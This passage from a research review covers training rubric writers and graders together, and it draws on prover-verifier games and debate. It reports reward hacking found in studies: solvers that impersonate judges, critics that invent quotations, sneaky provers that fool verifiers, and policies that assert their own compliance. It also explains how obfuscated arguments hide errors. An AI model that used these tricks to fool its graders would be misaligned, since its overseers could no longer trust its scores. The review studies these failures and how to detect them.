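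Ding and colleagues also removed the reference rubrics. In this self-supervised variant, the writer's reward combines spread, diversity and how much revised answers improve under its own rubric. The medical columns give the percentage of available points, MT-Bench scores the first reply in a conversation from 1 to 10, and FollowBench gives the percentage of instructions whose answers met every constraint.

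| Training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, the starting point | 23.75 | 45.67 | 7.50 | 38.76 |
| Fixed expert rubrics | 27.75 | 42.16 | 6.04 | 32.50 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.64 | 60.50 | 7.74 | 53.92 |
| EvoRubrics, self-supervised | 34.00 | 41.70 | 6.55 | 34.47 |

The self-supervised policy gained 10 points on the difficult HealthBench questions, which come from the same benchmark as its training prompts, and got worse on the other three tests. Those declines don't support Ding and colleagues' broad conclusion that the interaction between the two models is a rich enough signal by itself. But the policy trained on fixed expert rubrics also got worse on those three tests, so self-made criteria may not be the cause. Narrow medical training could have the same effect. Ding and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

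The rubrics themselves improved little. A separate test used generated rubrics to choose between two answers on 1,147 prompts. Rubrics from the untrained model led to the preferred answer 48.9% of the time, those from the self-supervised writer 51.0%, and those from the full system 51.9%. Guessing would score 50%, and chance could move a result by a point or two, so it isn't clear that any of the three did better than guessing.

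### Opposition needs an outside check

In EvoLM, a rubric stating the wrong answer, 576, could train the policy to give that answer and then earn the rubric writer a reward when it does. Opposite rewards would break this loop, because a critic rewarded as in RLAC would earn nothing when the policy agreed with its mistake. But if the policy gave the right answer, 144, and the critic objected that it should be 576, only a validator with access to the truth could reject the objection. Opposite rewards therefore discourage tests that are too weak, while discouraging false tests requires an outside check. EvoRubrics uses rewards that are only partly opposed, and its frozen grader applies each criterion without checking whether the criterion is right.

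Checks of this kind are easiest to build for code and simple facts. A short story has no reference solution for judging whether an objection is fair, and a critic rewarded for finding fault could always demand a different ending. Human preferences could settle some of these disputes, but using them would also bring back the biases that a writer and grader can exploit together.

The experiments also don't test the grader's side of the problem. The checker in RLAC, Code-A1 and EvoRubrics never learns, and GAD's discriminator learns but doesn't apply written criteria. So none of them can show whether an opponent would stop a writer and a learning grader from settling on a private reading of a criterion. An opponent that attacks the answers might miss such a reading, because the criterion's wording can still look reasonable when the grader's interpretation of it has changed.

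## What debate and prover-verifier games show

Prover-verifier games and some versions of debate train the judge as well as the model trying to persuade it. That model directs the judge's attention by offering a proof, a quotation or an objection, and the judge then decides. A rubric also directs a grader's attention, so the prover or debater roughly corresponds to the criteria writer, and the judge to the grader.

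However, Rubric-ARM rewards its writer for correct verdicts, while a prover or debater is rewarded for verdicts in its favor, whether or not they are correct.

### Who commits first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains two networks on yes-or-no questions. The *verifier* gains by answering correctly, and the *prover* gains whenever the verifier answers "yes". They cooperate when the true answer is "yes" and compete when it is "no". A good verifier is *complete*, meaning that some prover can convince it whenever the answer is "yes", and *sound*, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is "no".

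In their smallest example, the prover receives a bit and sends one token. It can send "1" only if the bit is 1 and "0" only if the bit is 0, so these tokens prove the bit's value. It can send any other token, such as "2", in either case. The verifier receives only the token and estimates the probability $q$ that the bit is 1. The prover's loss is $-\ln q$, so a higher estimate is always better for it.

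The outcome depends on which player commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other will choose its best reply. Game theorists call the result a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. Suppose the verifier commits first and accepts only "1". The prover will then send "1" whenever it can, and nothing it sends will help when the bit is 0, so the verifier is always right. If the verifier also accepted "2", the prover would send "2" whenever the bit was 0. A verifier that anticipates this will choose the sound rule and accept only "1".

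Now suppose the prover commits first. If it sends "1" for a 1 and "2" for a 0, the verifier learns that "2" means 0 and might lower its estimate there to 0.01. With both bits equally common and an estimate of 0.99 for the token "1", the prover's average loss is

$$\tfrac12(-\ln 0.99)+\tfrac12(-\ln 0.01)=2.31$$

If the prover sends "2" every time, the verifier's best estimate is 0.5, and the prover's loss is only $-\ln 0.5=0.69$. The prover therefore does best by sending messages that carry no information. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone".

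"Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games" proves that every equilibrium is complete and sound when the verifier commits to its strategy before seeing the question. If the verifier already knows the question when it chooses its strategy, it can memorize the answer and ignore the prover, much as an overfitted grader can ignore a rubric. In the paper's small example, when both sides choose at once, the sound rule is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the prover always sends "2" and the verifier ignores it. As in the criteria game, neither side can get out of the worse equilibrium by changing only its own strategy. Simultaneous gradient descent on this example still reached the sound rule from any starting point that gave every allowed token some probability.

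This result doesn't justify updating the grader first in Rubric-ARM. A side that commits first accounts for the other's reply, but each Rubric-ARM update treats the other model as fixed. The order of commitment also matters less when the two models share a reward, because either the criteria writer or the grader, if it led and accounted for the other's reply, would choose the best joint outcome.

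In an experiment more relevant to rubric training, Anil and colleagues trained a second prover-verifier pair "collaboratively", rewarding the prover when the verdict was correct, as Rubric-ARM rewards its writer. They then froze both verifiers and trained the provers to obtain a "yes" every time. The collaborative verifier accepted every false claim, while the verifier from the original game rejected them all. The paper's table reports the collaborative verifier's result as a precision of 0, but this must be specificity, which the caption also mentions, because accepting everything would give a precision of 0.5 on balanced data.

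A collaborative pair could agree that "5" means yes and "7" means no. This works perfectly until the prover sends "5" when the answer is no. The same failure occurred in a visual task, where the prover sent coordinates and the verifier had to determine the colour of a small plus sign but could look at only part of the image. The verifier from the original game rejected at least 99% of false claims, while the collaborative one rejected none.

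These were small networks with no prior language, so a pair built on Qwen3-8B would probably not fail so completely. A rubric writer also has no incentive to deceive its grader after training. But a policy trained on the grader's scores is rewarded for deceiving it, and the answers in Rubric-ARM's preference data were not optimized to fool that grader. Liu and Wang trained a policy on Rubric-ARM's reward, and it learned to assert its own compliance, which fits this pattern.

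### Helpful and sneaky provers

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) applied the idea to language models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. One prover plays two roles, depending on its prompt. In the "helpful" role it tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and in the "sneaky" role it tries to do so with incorrect ones. The prover and the verifier both learn, each from a separate half of the problems.

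Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average for its group. The prover's reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}c\,h\,V' & \text{if } V'>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for an incorrect one, and $h$ is +1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. Suppose four helpful solutions have relative scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2, and only the top one is correct. Their rewards are 2, −1, −1 and −1. In the sneaky role, the same solutions would earn −2, 1, −1 and −1.

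In each round, Kirchner and colleagues first train the verifier to rank correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from all earlier provers. They then train the prover against that verifier. Both models restart from their original weights each round, so only the stored solutions carry over. This makes it hard for the two models to build up a private convention, as they might under Rubric-ARM's continuous updates.

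The verifier became harder to fool. Sneaky provers that Kirchner and colleagues trained separately needed more and more steps to find an exploit. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's computing power, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 steps. A verifier with a thousandth remained exploitable until round 4. One with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. If so, building a writer and a grader from the same base model, as Rubric-ARM does, could make the grader's weaknesses easier to find.

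Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to check the solutions, with 45 seconds for each. When they trained a prover only for correctness, its solutions became long and eventually almost unreadable, and people judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge with each round. By the end, people judged them about as accurately as the starting model's solutions, even though the prover had become much more accurate. People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The judges had no part in the training, so the improvement on helpful solutions can't depend on a convention known only to the prover and its verifier.

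The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the prover trained for correctness alone, according to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026). Kim and Lee avoid this loss of accuracy, or "legibility tax", by training a solver for correctness first and then freezing it. A separate *translator* learns to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. Their solver, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, got 57.0% of test problems right before translation and 56.9% after, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained in roughly the original way. That prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

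Opposed roles did not always teach the verifier to look for errors. Kirchner and colleagues tried a different reward that prioritized being correct, or incorrect for the sneaky prover, over being convincing. Under this reward, the sneaky prover no longer needed steadily more steps to succeed. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the two roles quickly developed different writing styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style and learned little about mathematics. Writing style is an easy criterion in the sense used here, and the verifier could have relied on it even though its labels were correct and the sneaky prover was trained to fool it.

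In another variant, the prover had no assigned role and was trained only to maximize the verifier's score, as a policy is in ordinary training. The verifier again became harder to exploit over the rounds, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. This comparison also comes from a flawed pilot study, so at most it suggests that a grader can become more robust without the writing becoming easier for people to check.

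### A verifier that can ask questions

In the games above, the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) show in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that Anil and colleagues' guarantee depends on restricting the strategies each side can use. Without those restrictions, the game may have unsound equilibria, and it may also have sound protocols that are not equilibria. They propose a longer exchange in which the verifier also sends messages. They prove that its equilibria correspond to valid proofs if the verifier commits to a strategy first and both sides are judged by their worst-case performance.

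The first task was to decide whether two graphs have the same structure. The verifier can point to a random node in one graph and ask the prover for the matching node in the other. Verifiers that could ask these questions learned to recognize matching graphs almost perfectly, while one-message proofs and debate brought no improvement. A rubric resembles a one-message proof, since the grader can't ask the writer what a criterion means.

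Hammond and Adam-Day then fine-tuned GPT-4o as the prover and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier for eight rounds. The task was to decide whether a program met its specification, and half of the programs contained a subtle bug. Every protocol outperformed a verifier trained alone, the best by around 11%.

However, the verifier trained alone was a weak baseline. It initially rejected most programs, and fine-tuning kept only the examples it had judged correctly. Most of those were rejections, so it learned to reject even more. The judge in the debate version had the same problem. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some verdicts with the true labels, the verifier trained alone became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little. Part of the interactive protocols' original advantage therefore came from how the baseline had been trained. The change improved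 every protocol's worst-case results, and debate did especially well on that measure.

### Opposed debaters and lone consultants

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose a game in which two copies of a model take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then judges which copy gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so the debaters can't both gain by colluding, and each has a reason to point out the other's errors. This holds even if a single model plays both sides, because its total reward doesn't depend on the verdict.

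However, the argument concerns the two debaters, not the relation between a debater and the judge. Rubric-ARM pairs a single writer with a grader, and that writer has no opponent, so the argument doesn't apply unless a second writer is added.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about short stories. Each debater defended an assigned answer and could read the story, while the judge saw only the passages the debaters quoted. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that had been trained on human verdicts from earlier debates and was not updated while the debaters trained. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in that debater's answer.

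For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained *consultants*, which argue for an assigned answer without an opponent and defend the wrong one half the time. They also combined two consultancies, one for each answer, by either averaging the judge's separate verdicts or showing the judge both sets of arguments. The table gives the judge's accuracy averaged over training.

| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
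|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| Two consultants, judged together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

As the debaters improved, their win rate against other versions rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. The consultants also became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy showed no upward trend. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from letting the judge see the case for each answer. The debaters' replies to each other added little, and one-turn debates without replies produced equally accurate verdicts.

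Arnesen and colleagues also checked whether the models had learned to persuade one particular judge. They had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same kinds of arguments and compared each model version's win rate under the two judges. The win rates had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Trained debaters also quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before this training, while consultants quoted fewer. Nearly everything a trained consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

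This is good evidence that having an opponent reduced adaptation to a single judge. But both judges came from the GPT-4 family, so they may share weaknesses that the test couldn't reveal. A high correlation also shows only that the two judges ranked the versions similarly, and they could still have disagreed on individual debates.

### Exploiting the judge in a debate

Debate can help a judge because some persuasive tricks cancel out when both sides use them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the evidence gives the judge log-odds of 1 in favour of the right answer, a probability of 73%. If a lone consultant arguing for the wrong answer shifts the log-odds by 2 through repetition and a confident tone, the probability falls to 27%. In a debate, the opponent can use the same trick to shift the log-odds back, and the probability returns to 73%. The shifts cancel only if the trick is equally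 available to both sides and equally effective for true and false answers.

Many debates aren't symmetrical in this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions. A weaker, frozen Gemini model acted as the judge. It read each solution and critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, without access to the true answers. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, before any penalties for bad formatting or long critiques.

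Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained passages that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady, whereas the peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained on the true answers. Slower learning may account for some of the delay in exploiting the judge, because Kenton and colleagues reduced the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train the solver. It wouldn't explain the higher peak as easily.

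These results required limiting critiques to 100 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long text. Kenton and colleagues think that exploiting the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. The limit kept the solver and critic in balance, but a critic may not be able to explain a subtle error in so few words.

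The rewards also overrode the critic's instructions. Although one prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, it learned to attack nearly all of them, often by complaining about ambiguous wording. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate, though the replies contained accusations and text in capital letters.

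Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debates about code and logic puzzles helped only when the critic was better at recognizing correct answers than the judge alone. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening position, and later replies did not affect the verdict.

It is less clear whether the critic has to learn. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training without changing any model's weights. It sampled many solutions and critiques and selected those that did best with a fixed judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the win rate but lowered accuracy, and adding an ordinary critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Selecting the most persuasive critiques produced no detectable further gain. Kenton and colleagues, however, found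 that frozen critics did no better than no critic. The experiments differ in many ways, and Arcadia Alignment used only 28 questions in its main tests. The group suggests that training the critic may matter only under stronger optimization.

### Arguments that neither side can check

A dishonest debater can also win without exploiting any bias in the judge, by splitting a false claim into many smaller claims so that only one is false and nobody can find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the "obfuscated arguments problem" and gives prime numbers as an example.

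Suppose a number is the product of two large primes, and debater A claims it is prime. A divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and, for each range, claims that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Debater B can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but finding the factor could take far too long. If the rules require B to challenge one range, B has to guess, and picks the false claim only one time in ten. The other nine times, the claim B challenges is true and A wins.

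Prover-estimator debate changes what B has to do. Instead of choosing a claim to attack, B gives each one a probability of being true, and A can then challenge an estimate. B can assign 0.9 to all ten ranges without knowing where the factor is. A can't tell the false claim from the true ones either, so it has no reliable way to show that any particular estimate is wrong. If A tries the same trick again at the next stage, B's estimate is off by at most $1/q^2$, where $q$ is the number of smaller claims. The errors across all of them then add up to at most

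$$q\times\frac{1}{q^2}=\frac1q$$

which is 0.1 for ten claims. This protects the final answer only if errors of that size don't change it. The reply is also a mathematical result about an idealized protocol, so it doesn't show that language models would learn to make such estimates.

Rubrics could hide errors in a similar way. A writer might replace "the proof is correct" with twenty criteria, one for each step, that all seem easy to check. If one step is wrong and the grader can't tell which, the proof could earn full marks. Even if the grader found the error, the proof would lose only a twentieth of its marks. Making every criterion easier to check doesn't guarantee that the rubric as a whole becomes easier to grade correctly.

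### Judges that learn alongside debaters

Few experiments have trained a debate judge together with the debaters. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes one that used versions of Claude 2 and a similar story-reading task. The debaters learned to persuade the judge, while the judge learned from the correct answers. Neither debater saw the other's argument. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%.

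Radhakrishnan tested each version of the judge on arguments from debaters at different stages of training and found that it improved against more than just the debaters it was facing at the time. But all of these debaters came from the same run, so the test doesn't show how the judge would do with unfamiliar ones. Stronger debaters did not clearly lead to more accurate verdicts, though they did in Arnesen and colleagues' later experiment with a frozen judge.

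*Beyond Risk Cues* (2026), which uses debate to detect scam videos, deals with a different problem. If a judge learns from debates about videos the debater has already trained on, the arguments may differ from those it will face later. The paper therefore splits the training data in two and trains a debater on one half, which then generates debates about the other half for the judge to train on. The judge also sees debates by a stronger teacher and some videos with no debate. The debater and judge are trained separately, in sequence, and the debater doesn't learn from the judge's verdicts, so the two have little chance to develop a convention.

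Nobody seems to have tested whether debaters drift towards what persuades a judge that is learning with them. One could test this by comparing their win rates under that judge with their win rates under an equally able judge from outside the training. Arnesen and colleagues made this comparison, but with a frozen judge. Kirchner and colleagues' tests with people come closest because their verifier did learn, but it restarted in every round and the prover had no opponent.

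A learning judge could correct its biases as the debaters exploit them, but only if the labels it learns from don't have the same biases. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause a large error in what a model learns from debates. They also describe cases in which adversarial debate isn't the best way to learn from a judge.

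In rubric training, the closest equivalent of a debate would have two writers propose criteria that favour opposite answers. Neither writer would benefit from an easy criterion that made the other side win, and each would have a reason to expose false or irrelevant criteria. Each would still gain from wording that the grader misreads in its favour. The writers would also have to see the answers to argue for them, so this design would lose the protection that Rubric-ARM gets from showing its writer only the prompt.

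## Tests that separate co-adaptation from real improvement

An evaluator can find out why a trained writer and grader reach more correct verdicts together by changing one part of the system and keeping the rest fixed. Researchers have mostly done this for systems with a frozen grader, so they know more about how to run these tests than about what the results would be for jointly trained pairs like Rubric-ARM.

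### Swapping the grader

The most direct test is to give the writer's rubrics to a grader it never trained with. If accuracy rises as much as it did with the original grader, the writer has learned something general. If the gain disappears, either the criteria suit only the original grader or the new grader isn't capable enough to use them.

Li and colleagues ran this test on EvoLM, whose writer had trained with a frozen Qwen3-1.7B. They gave four graders rubrics from the trained writer and from the untrained Qwen3-8B. The figures are percentages of correct choices on RewardBench 2 and on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

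| Grader | RewardBench 2, untrained writer | RewardBench 2, trained writer | JudgeBench, untrained writer | JudgeBench, trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (training partner) | 26.2 | 46.0 | 36.6 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7 | 62.4 | 49.3 | 63.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 40.5 | 43.9 | 37.9 | 40.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 35.8 |

Training the writer raises the RewardBench 2 score by 22.7 points with Qwen3-8B as the grader and by 3.4 with OLMo, but lowers it by 1.4 with Mistral. This suggests that the writer adapted partly to the Qwen family. The writer started as Qwen3-8B, and models in the same family learn from similar data and may interpret a phrase in similar ways.

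The split is sharper without the benchmark's "Ties" category, in which questions have several equally correct answers. Over the other five categories, the average gain is 14.4 points with Qwen3-1.7B and 14.9 with Qwen3-8B, but 0.8 with Mistral and −0.9 with OLMo.

The rival explanation is that OLMo and Mistral are less able graders. OLMo starts level with Qwen3-8B when both use the untrained writer's rubrics, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. But accuracy with vague rubrics may not predict how well a grader applies detailed ones. On JudgeBench, Mistral gains almost as much as Qwen3-8B, which complicates the family explanation. Part of Mistral's gain may come from fewer ties, since ties probably count as errors, which would explain why its 35.8% is still below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

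Giving all the graders the same human-written rubrics would help decide between the explanations. If OLMo gained as much as Qwen3-8B from human rubrics but much less from EvoLM's rubrics, low ability couldn't explain the smaller gain. Li and colleagues don't report that comparison.

A writer and a grader can also be well matched without any joint training. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, changed only the writer, and measured accuracy against human preferences between images. Accuracy was 75.9% with no rubric, 77.5% with rubrics from the small Qwen3-VL-8B, 78.3% with GPT-5's and 79.2% with Gemini's own. Qwen's rubrics gave about half the gain that Gemini's did, and GPT-5's gave about three-quarters, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the writer and grader being the same model. Gemini's rubrics may have beaten GPT-5's because they came from the same model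 as the grader, because they were better, or by chance. A swap test of a jointly trained pair therefore needs the same swap before training as a baseline.

### Swaps involving Rubric-ARM

In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest thing to a swap test on a pair in which both models learned. They tested Rubric-ARM's released models on RubricBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, then replaced its grader with the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

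| Writer | Grader | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric-ARM | Rubric-ARM | 48.6% |
| Rubric-ARM | GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% |
| None | GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-120B | 59.0% |
| Human experts | GPT-OSS-120B | 83.1% |

The outside grader did slightly better than the training partner, so this result doesn't suggest that the rubrics work only within the pair. But the partner has 8 billion parameters and the outside grader has 120 billion, so only a large partner advantage would outweigh the difference in ability. The comparison between the second and third rows is more worrying, because GPT-OSS-120B was less accurate with Rubric-ARM's rubrics than with none. This suggests a problem in the criteria, although a gap of 3.2 points on 1,147 pairs could be partly chance.

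Other trained writers have the same problem. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) tested trained rubric writers on nine evaluation sets and found that they did well on chat but scored lower on average than a model that was only prompted to write a rubric.

### Swapping the policy

A writer can also adapt to the policy whose answers it sees. Li and colleagues froze EvoLM's writer and used its rubrics to train two new policies. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.2% on twelve benchmarks with these rubrics, compared with 64.4% with rubrics written by GPT-4.1. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 46.9% with EvoLM's rubrics and 45.7% with GPT-4.1's.

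The rubrics were clearly usable by other policies. Their advantage over GPT-4.1 is thin, though, because most of it comes from a single benchmark for each model. Qwen3-4B gained 7.8 points on the programming test HumanEval+, while Llama gained 12.6 on the knowledge test MMLU but lost 8.6 on HumanEval+. Testing the rubrics on other policies also doesn't measure adaptation to the grader.

### Does the grader use the rubric at all?

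A grader can appear to follow a rubric while mostly relying on its own impression of the answer. An evaluator can check for this by removing the rubric, replacing it with one written for another prompt, or reversing a criterion. If the verdicts barely change, the criteria have little effect on them, so training the writer to produce better criteria can't have contributed much. If the verdicts change, the grader is using the rubric, but the criteria may still be bad.

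In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed criteria from HealthBench and kept the answers fixed. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases when the answers came from Gemma and 32.2% when they came from Llama. When the researchers kept the criterion fixed and replaced an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

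Another model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers. Bagaria and colleagues checked them by hand, but any mistakes they missed would make the grader look worse. They also trained a classifier that predicted the verdicts better than chance from the criterion alone. Some requirements are easier to meet than others, so this result doesn't necessarily show a fault in the grader.

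*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) reports that the strictness of verdicts depends more on the rubric's content than on the choice of grader. The two findings are compatible because a demanding rubric could make a grader fail more answers overall even if the grader often misjudges which answers meet a particular criterion.

Removing the grading instructions can also reduce agreement between graders. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three language models graded essays from the Thai bar exam. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the grading regulation and to 0.47 without the model answer. Agreement is evidence only that the graders are consistent, because all three can share the same wrong standard.

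Paraphrasing would be a particularly useful version of this test for a jointly trained pair. Someone could reword each criterion without changing its meaning and give both versions to the trained grader and to an outside one. If only the trained grader's accuracy fell on the reworded criteria, it would be relying on phrasing it had learned from its partner. In the birdwatching example, changing "directly address the question" to "respond to the question asked" would show whether Rubric-ARROW's grader still applied the criterion as if it meant "answer correctly".

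### Comparing generated criteria with human ones

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 answer pairs that are hard to judge at a glance. In many of them, the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long as the better one, better formatted, or more confident in tone. Experts wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. Each grader then judged the same pairs with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, and with the experts' rubric.

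| Grader | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The grader is the same in every column, so the gap of 22 to 28 points between the last two columns measures how far the generated criteria fall short of the human rubrics. The errors that remain with human rubrics occur when the grader misapplies criteria or when a pair has no clear winner.

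One prompt asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries to another query language "to handle all the cases", which isn't feasible. The human-written rubric required the answer to say so. The generated rubric required particular software libraries, and led the grader to prefer an answer that falsely claimed to be complete. A grader that applied those criteria perfectly would still have made that mistake.

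Sampling more generated rubrics didn't close the gap. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. But Gemini 3 Flash improved from 75.4% with two human criteria per prompt to 85.3% with eight.

Generated criteria can come much closer to human rubrics, though. Sun and colleagues built a bank of criteria by asking a model what separated the better answer from the worse one in existing preference pairs, then trained a small selector to choose six for each prompt. With GPT-OSS-120B as a frozen grader, their method scored 82.8% on RubricBench, just below the 83.1% they measured with human rubrics. Their preference pairs came from HelpSteer3, which is also one of RubricBench's sources. They removed training examples that shared wording with the benchmark, but the two datasets may still reward similar qualities, so the result may not carry over fully to unrelated prompts.

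Ding and colleagues used RubricBench for their EvoRubrics writer, whose accuracy of about 52% looks weaker still beside these figures.

On ResearchQA, EvoLM's rubrics agree with expert rubrics 8.3 points more than GPT-4.1's do, but only 2.1 points more than those of the untrained Qwen3-8B. The lead over the untrained model grows to 9.7 points on pairs that the experts' rubrics separate more clearly. On HealthBench, the lead over the untrained model is 5.4 points across all pairs. Repeating the test with an outside grader would show how much of these gains depends on the grader used in training.

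Human rubrics aren't a perfect standard either. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. However, a panel of five expert personas played by GPT-5.5 decided which criteria were essential.

They also deliberately damaged good rubrics and tracked 17 measures of quality, none of which required grading an answer. Merging criteria raised one measure of relevance even though it made the rubric worse. EvoLM's writer combined several checks into single criteria during training, so a measure like that could have risen even if the rubrics weren't improving.

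### Editing answers to see whether scores move together

Matching criteria by meaning depends heavily on what counts as a match. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, found that the overlap between generated and expert rubrics could be about 0.5 or as low as 0.1, depending on the instructions for matching. They propose editing an answer until it meets every generated criterion and then checking whether it also meets more of the expert's:

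$$Q^{+}=\frac{\text{net number of expert criteria gained}}{\text{number of expert criteria the original answer failed}}$$

If an answer meets six of ten expert criteria before the edit and seven afterwards, $Q^{+}$ is 25%. The reverse test is to edit the answer so that it fails every generated criterion, then count the expert criteria it no longer meets.

Skalnes and colleagues applied both tests to 105 HealthBench questions, using rubrics from three models that had not trained with a grader. Changing answers to fail the generated rubrics made them fail 55–70% of the expert criteria they had previously met. Changing answers to pass the rubrics produced a statistically significant gain only with rubrics from Claude Opus 5, and that gain was 11%. The generated rubrics were much better for detecting damage than for guiding improvement.

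Training repeatedly pushes a policy to pass more criteria, so $Q^{+}$ is the more relevant figure for a writer that supplies rewards. Comparing $Q^{+}$ before and after joint training would show whether meeting the writer's criteria had become a better or worse way to meet an expert's.

### Training a policy and checking it from outside

Testing on a fixed set of answers can't show what happens when a policy starts searching for high scores. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only the policy, but their experiment is still useful for jointly trained pairs because it separates grader errors from gaps in the rubric.

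To measure grader errors, they kept the answers and rubrics fixed and changed the grader. The weak training grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on about 92% in both fields. Every 25 training steps, the panel re-checked answers to 300 prompts. Let $N_k$ be 1 if criterion $k$ has just earned credit that it didn't have at the previous check, and let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel members reject that credit. With weights $w_k$, the exploitation rate is

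$$E=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

If a policy newly earns credit for criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the first, the rate is 50%. In science, as in medicine, the measured rate rose with the weak grader, from 63% to 75%. With the strong grader, it stayed between 19% and 28% in science.

The two graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. Of the false credits, 36% were for criteria that were only partly met, 35% were for content the grader had inferred, and 29% were for loose matches of topic or concept. An outside grader may therefore share the training grader's weaknesses and miss the same errors.

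To find gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same judges compare the same answers with and without the rubric. As described earlier, the preference reversed. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the medical policy trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of prompts, but without them they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a scale from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% rewarded correctness or avoiding a fault.

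They also devised a warning sign that needs no outside grader. It measures the probability that the policy, without the rubric, assigns to answers it wrote with the rubric in view. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak grader's reward kept rising almost to the end.

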